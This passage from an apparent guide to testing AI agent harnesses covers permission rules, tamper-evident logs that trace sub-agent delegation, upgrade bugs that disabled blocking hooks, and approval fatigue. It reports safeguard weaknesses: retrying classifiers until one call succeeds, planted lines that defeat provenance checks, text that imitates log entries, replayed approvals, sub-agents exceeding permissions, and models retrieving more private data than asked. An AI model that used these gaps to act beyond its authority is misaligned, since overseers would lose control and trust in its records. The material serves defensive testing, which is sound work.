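These results are weak evidence of how well the checks would hold against an attacker, who can try again after each failure. At a true rate of 4.9%, someone with 60 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also choose the wording that works best, as with the 96% for claims of seniority, and adjust it after reading each refusal. If a call would do serious harm, a fixed rule should block it regardless of the classifier's output.

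### Tracing a call through its parents

The sub-agent cases are convincing only if the log connects each call to the person whose permission it used. Making that connection takes several steps in a large session. In Claude Code, for example, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, down to five levels, according to Matins (2026), a digest of the product's release notes.

Shah and Kathrotia propose a common record for every point at which a harness moves information or starts an action. These are the fields that matter most for permissions:

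| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Session, step and time | Puts events in order |
| Hash of the previous record | Reveals altered or deleted records |
| Acting component and responsible person or organisation | Separates a sub-agent's action from the user's |
| Tool and arguments | Identifies the exact call |
| Permission used, approval identifier and execution count | Connects the call to a decision and reveals replays |
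| Sources and trust labels of the inputs | Reveals text from strangers that influenced the call |
| Checks run and their results, marked as fixed rules or model judgements | Identifies what allowed or refused the call |
| For each delegation: the task, the permissions passed on and the result returned | Connects the child to its parent |

The format doesn't list the parent's identifier, the policy version or the hash of the tool's definition as separate fields, so a team should add them. The team should also record how somebody gave consent. Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude Code permanently recorded an organisation's settings as accepted after a non-interactive run, although no user had seen the consent dialog.

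To test the log, the tester picks a permitted call by a sub-agent's own child and works backwards:

1. Find the call and the permission it used.
2. Find the delegation that gave the child this permission, and confirm that its parent held it too.
3. Repeat this until the trail reaches the main agent.
4. Find the user's approval or the policy rule that granted the permission there.

If a link is missing, nobody could later tell who authorised the call, so the tester should reject the deployment even if all 20 refusals were correct.

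The harness has to write these records itself and store them where the agent can't change them. A model's account of why it acted may be wrong, and text in a tool's output can imitate a log entry. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple check of where text came from in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers prevented this by tying each tool result to the call that produced it.

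Shah and Kathrotia built the format and tested it on 240 runs. Half of the runs contained one of six kinds of planted fault, including replayed approvals and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions.

| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
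| Full format, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full format with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that link inputs to outputs lowered the last figure from 98.3% to 48.3%. The figure was 65.0% without the fields for authorisation and for the model server's stored state. Recording a delegation took about 15 microseconds, and a record averaged 524 bytes, so speed and storage are weak reasons to leave fields out.

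The detection rates are probably higher than a team would get in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia designed the format around these kinds of fault and then planted the faults themselves. They acknowledge that live systems still need broader tests. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but by the same calculation as before, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

### Repeating the test after upgrades

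An upgrade can remove a check without any change to the team's settings. Classmethod (2026), a technology company that summarises Claude Code's release notes, reports a confirmed case in which Claude Code stopped loading plugins enabled with the `--settings` option. The bug began in version 2.1.181, released in mid-June, and Classmethod reported the fix in 2.1.214 on 18 July. Any hook in those plugins that blocked certain calls didn't run for about a month. Version 2.1.214 also fixed hooks that failed to block a call when their output had the wrong format.

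Many other faults match cases in the test. The following come from Anthropic, Matins, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026):

| Fixed in | Fault | Case that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.27 | A rule allowing all shell commands overrode a rule to ask before `rm` | Forbidden argument |
| 2.1.178 | A sub-agent's file could not block a whole MCP server | Sub-agent, denied tool |
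| 2.1.246 | Some sessions that stopped in plan mode resumed outside it | Resumed session, denied tool |
| 2.1.260 | File rules had no effect if the path contained parentheses | Forbidden argument |

The last fault would appear only if the test used a path with parentheses. Similarly, rules with a wildcard in a web domain blocked nothing before version 2.1.172, according to Matins. The tester should therefore copy the deployment's real rules, including any unusual characters, instead of writing simpler ones.

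Vendors also change permissions on purpose. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stopped showing prompts for tool calls that a mod makes itself, even where the user has an ask rule. Deny rules and organisation policies still apply. In auto and bypass modes, mods that Claude writes now turn on without a prompt. A team that relied on an ask rule to catch a mod's calls now needs a deny rule instead. It would notice the change only by reading the release notes or running the test.

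The 20 cases can run automatically before each upgrade reaches users, with a scripted stand-in for the model. The team should also run them after changes to servers, plugins or managed settings. They should run weekly even if nothing has visibly changed, because Claude Code downloads feature flags, settings that can change its behaviour without a new version. OpenAI (2026) added similar tests to Codex's source code. They check that a skill, a package of instructions and code, inherits the current sandbox, and that reusing a saved approval doesn't widen its permissions.

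### What published evaluations leave out

Most benchmarks can't replace this test because they measure other things. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) notes that standard benchmarks score whether the agent finished its task, not whether it stayed within its authority. Security benchmarks, such as those used to test Progent and SEAgent, also measure how often attacks succeed.

Other tests measure the model's restraint. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tools for reaching private data, and all seven retrieved more than the request called for. The best predictor of this was how vague the request was. These findings can help with choosing a model or writing instructions, but the calls were available to the models, so the study didn't test whether a harness would refuse a forbidden one.

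Zhou and Zhang point out that a normal run can leave excessive permissions unused. A sub-agent that holds `deploy` by mistake but never calls it would get a perfect score. They want benchmarks to withdraw permissions during a run, repeat requests at the same moment, and count blocked attempts, executed violations and wrongly refused actions separately. Logs have also received little attention. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from evidence to action, though they don't claim to have found every relevant work.

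False refusals matter because users who get too many of them will turn the checks off. *Mind the GAP* includes 3,888 runs of legitimate requests to measure them. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), rules for forbidden actions fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of runs of harmless tasks, depending on the model. Some of those may have been real violations. If they were all false alarms, a team with 50 runs a day would see roughly one a day.

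#### Approval fatigue

An ask rule passes the test above when the prompt appears, but the test doesn't show whether anyone reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

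Fewer permission prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group got an approval prompt for every action. Another first wrote rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and got 10.9 prompts on average.

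The group with rules blocked fewer of the unwanted actions, by 20 percentage points. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Developers may do better with commands they understand, but they also seem to refuse rarely, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts.

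Researchers still don't know how much of this is due to fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows, and leaves this for later studies to test. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to deliver, so a harness shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

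Vendors are trying to remove the permission prompts instead. OpenAI presents the sandbox as a way to let routine commands run without asking the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that replaces the user's approval when Codex wants to cross the sandbox's boundary. That agent is also a model, so testing it requires the repeated runs too. Yan cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were ambiguous.

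To measure the problem, a tester can run a normal working session on the test copy, add a few harmless requests that clearly exceed the task, and count how many the real users refuse. If the users approve most of these requests, the team should treat every ask rule in its policy as an allow rule when deciding whether to accept the deployment.
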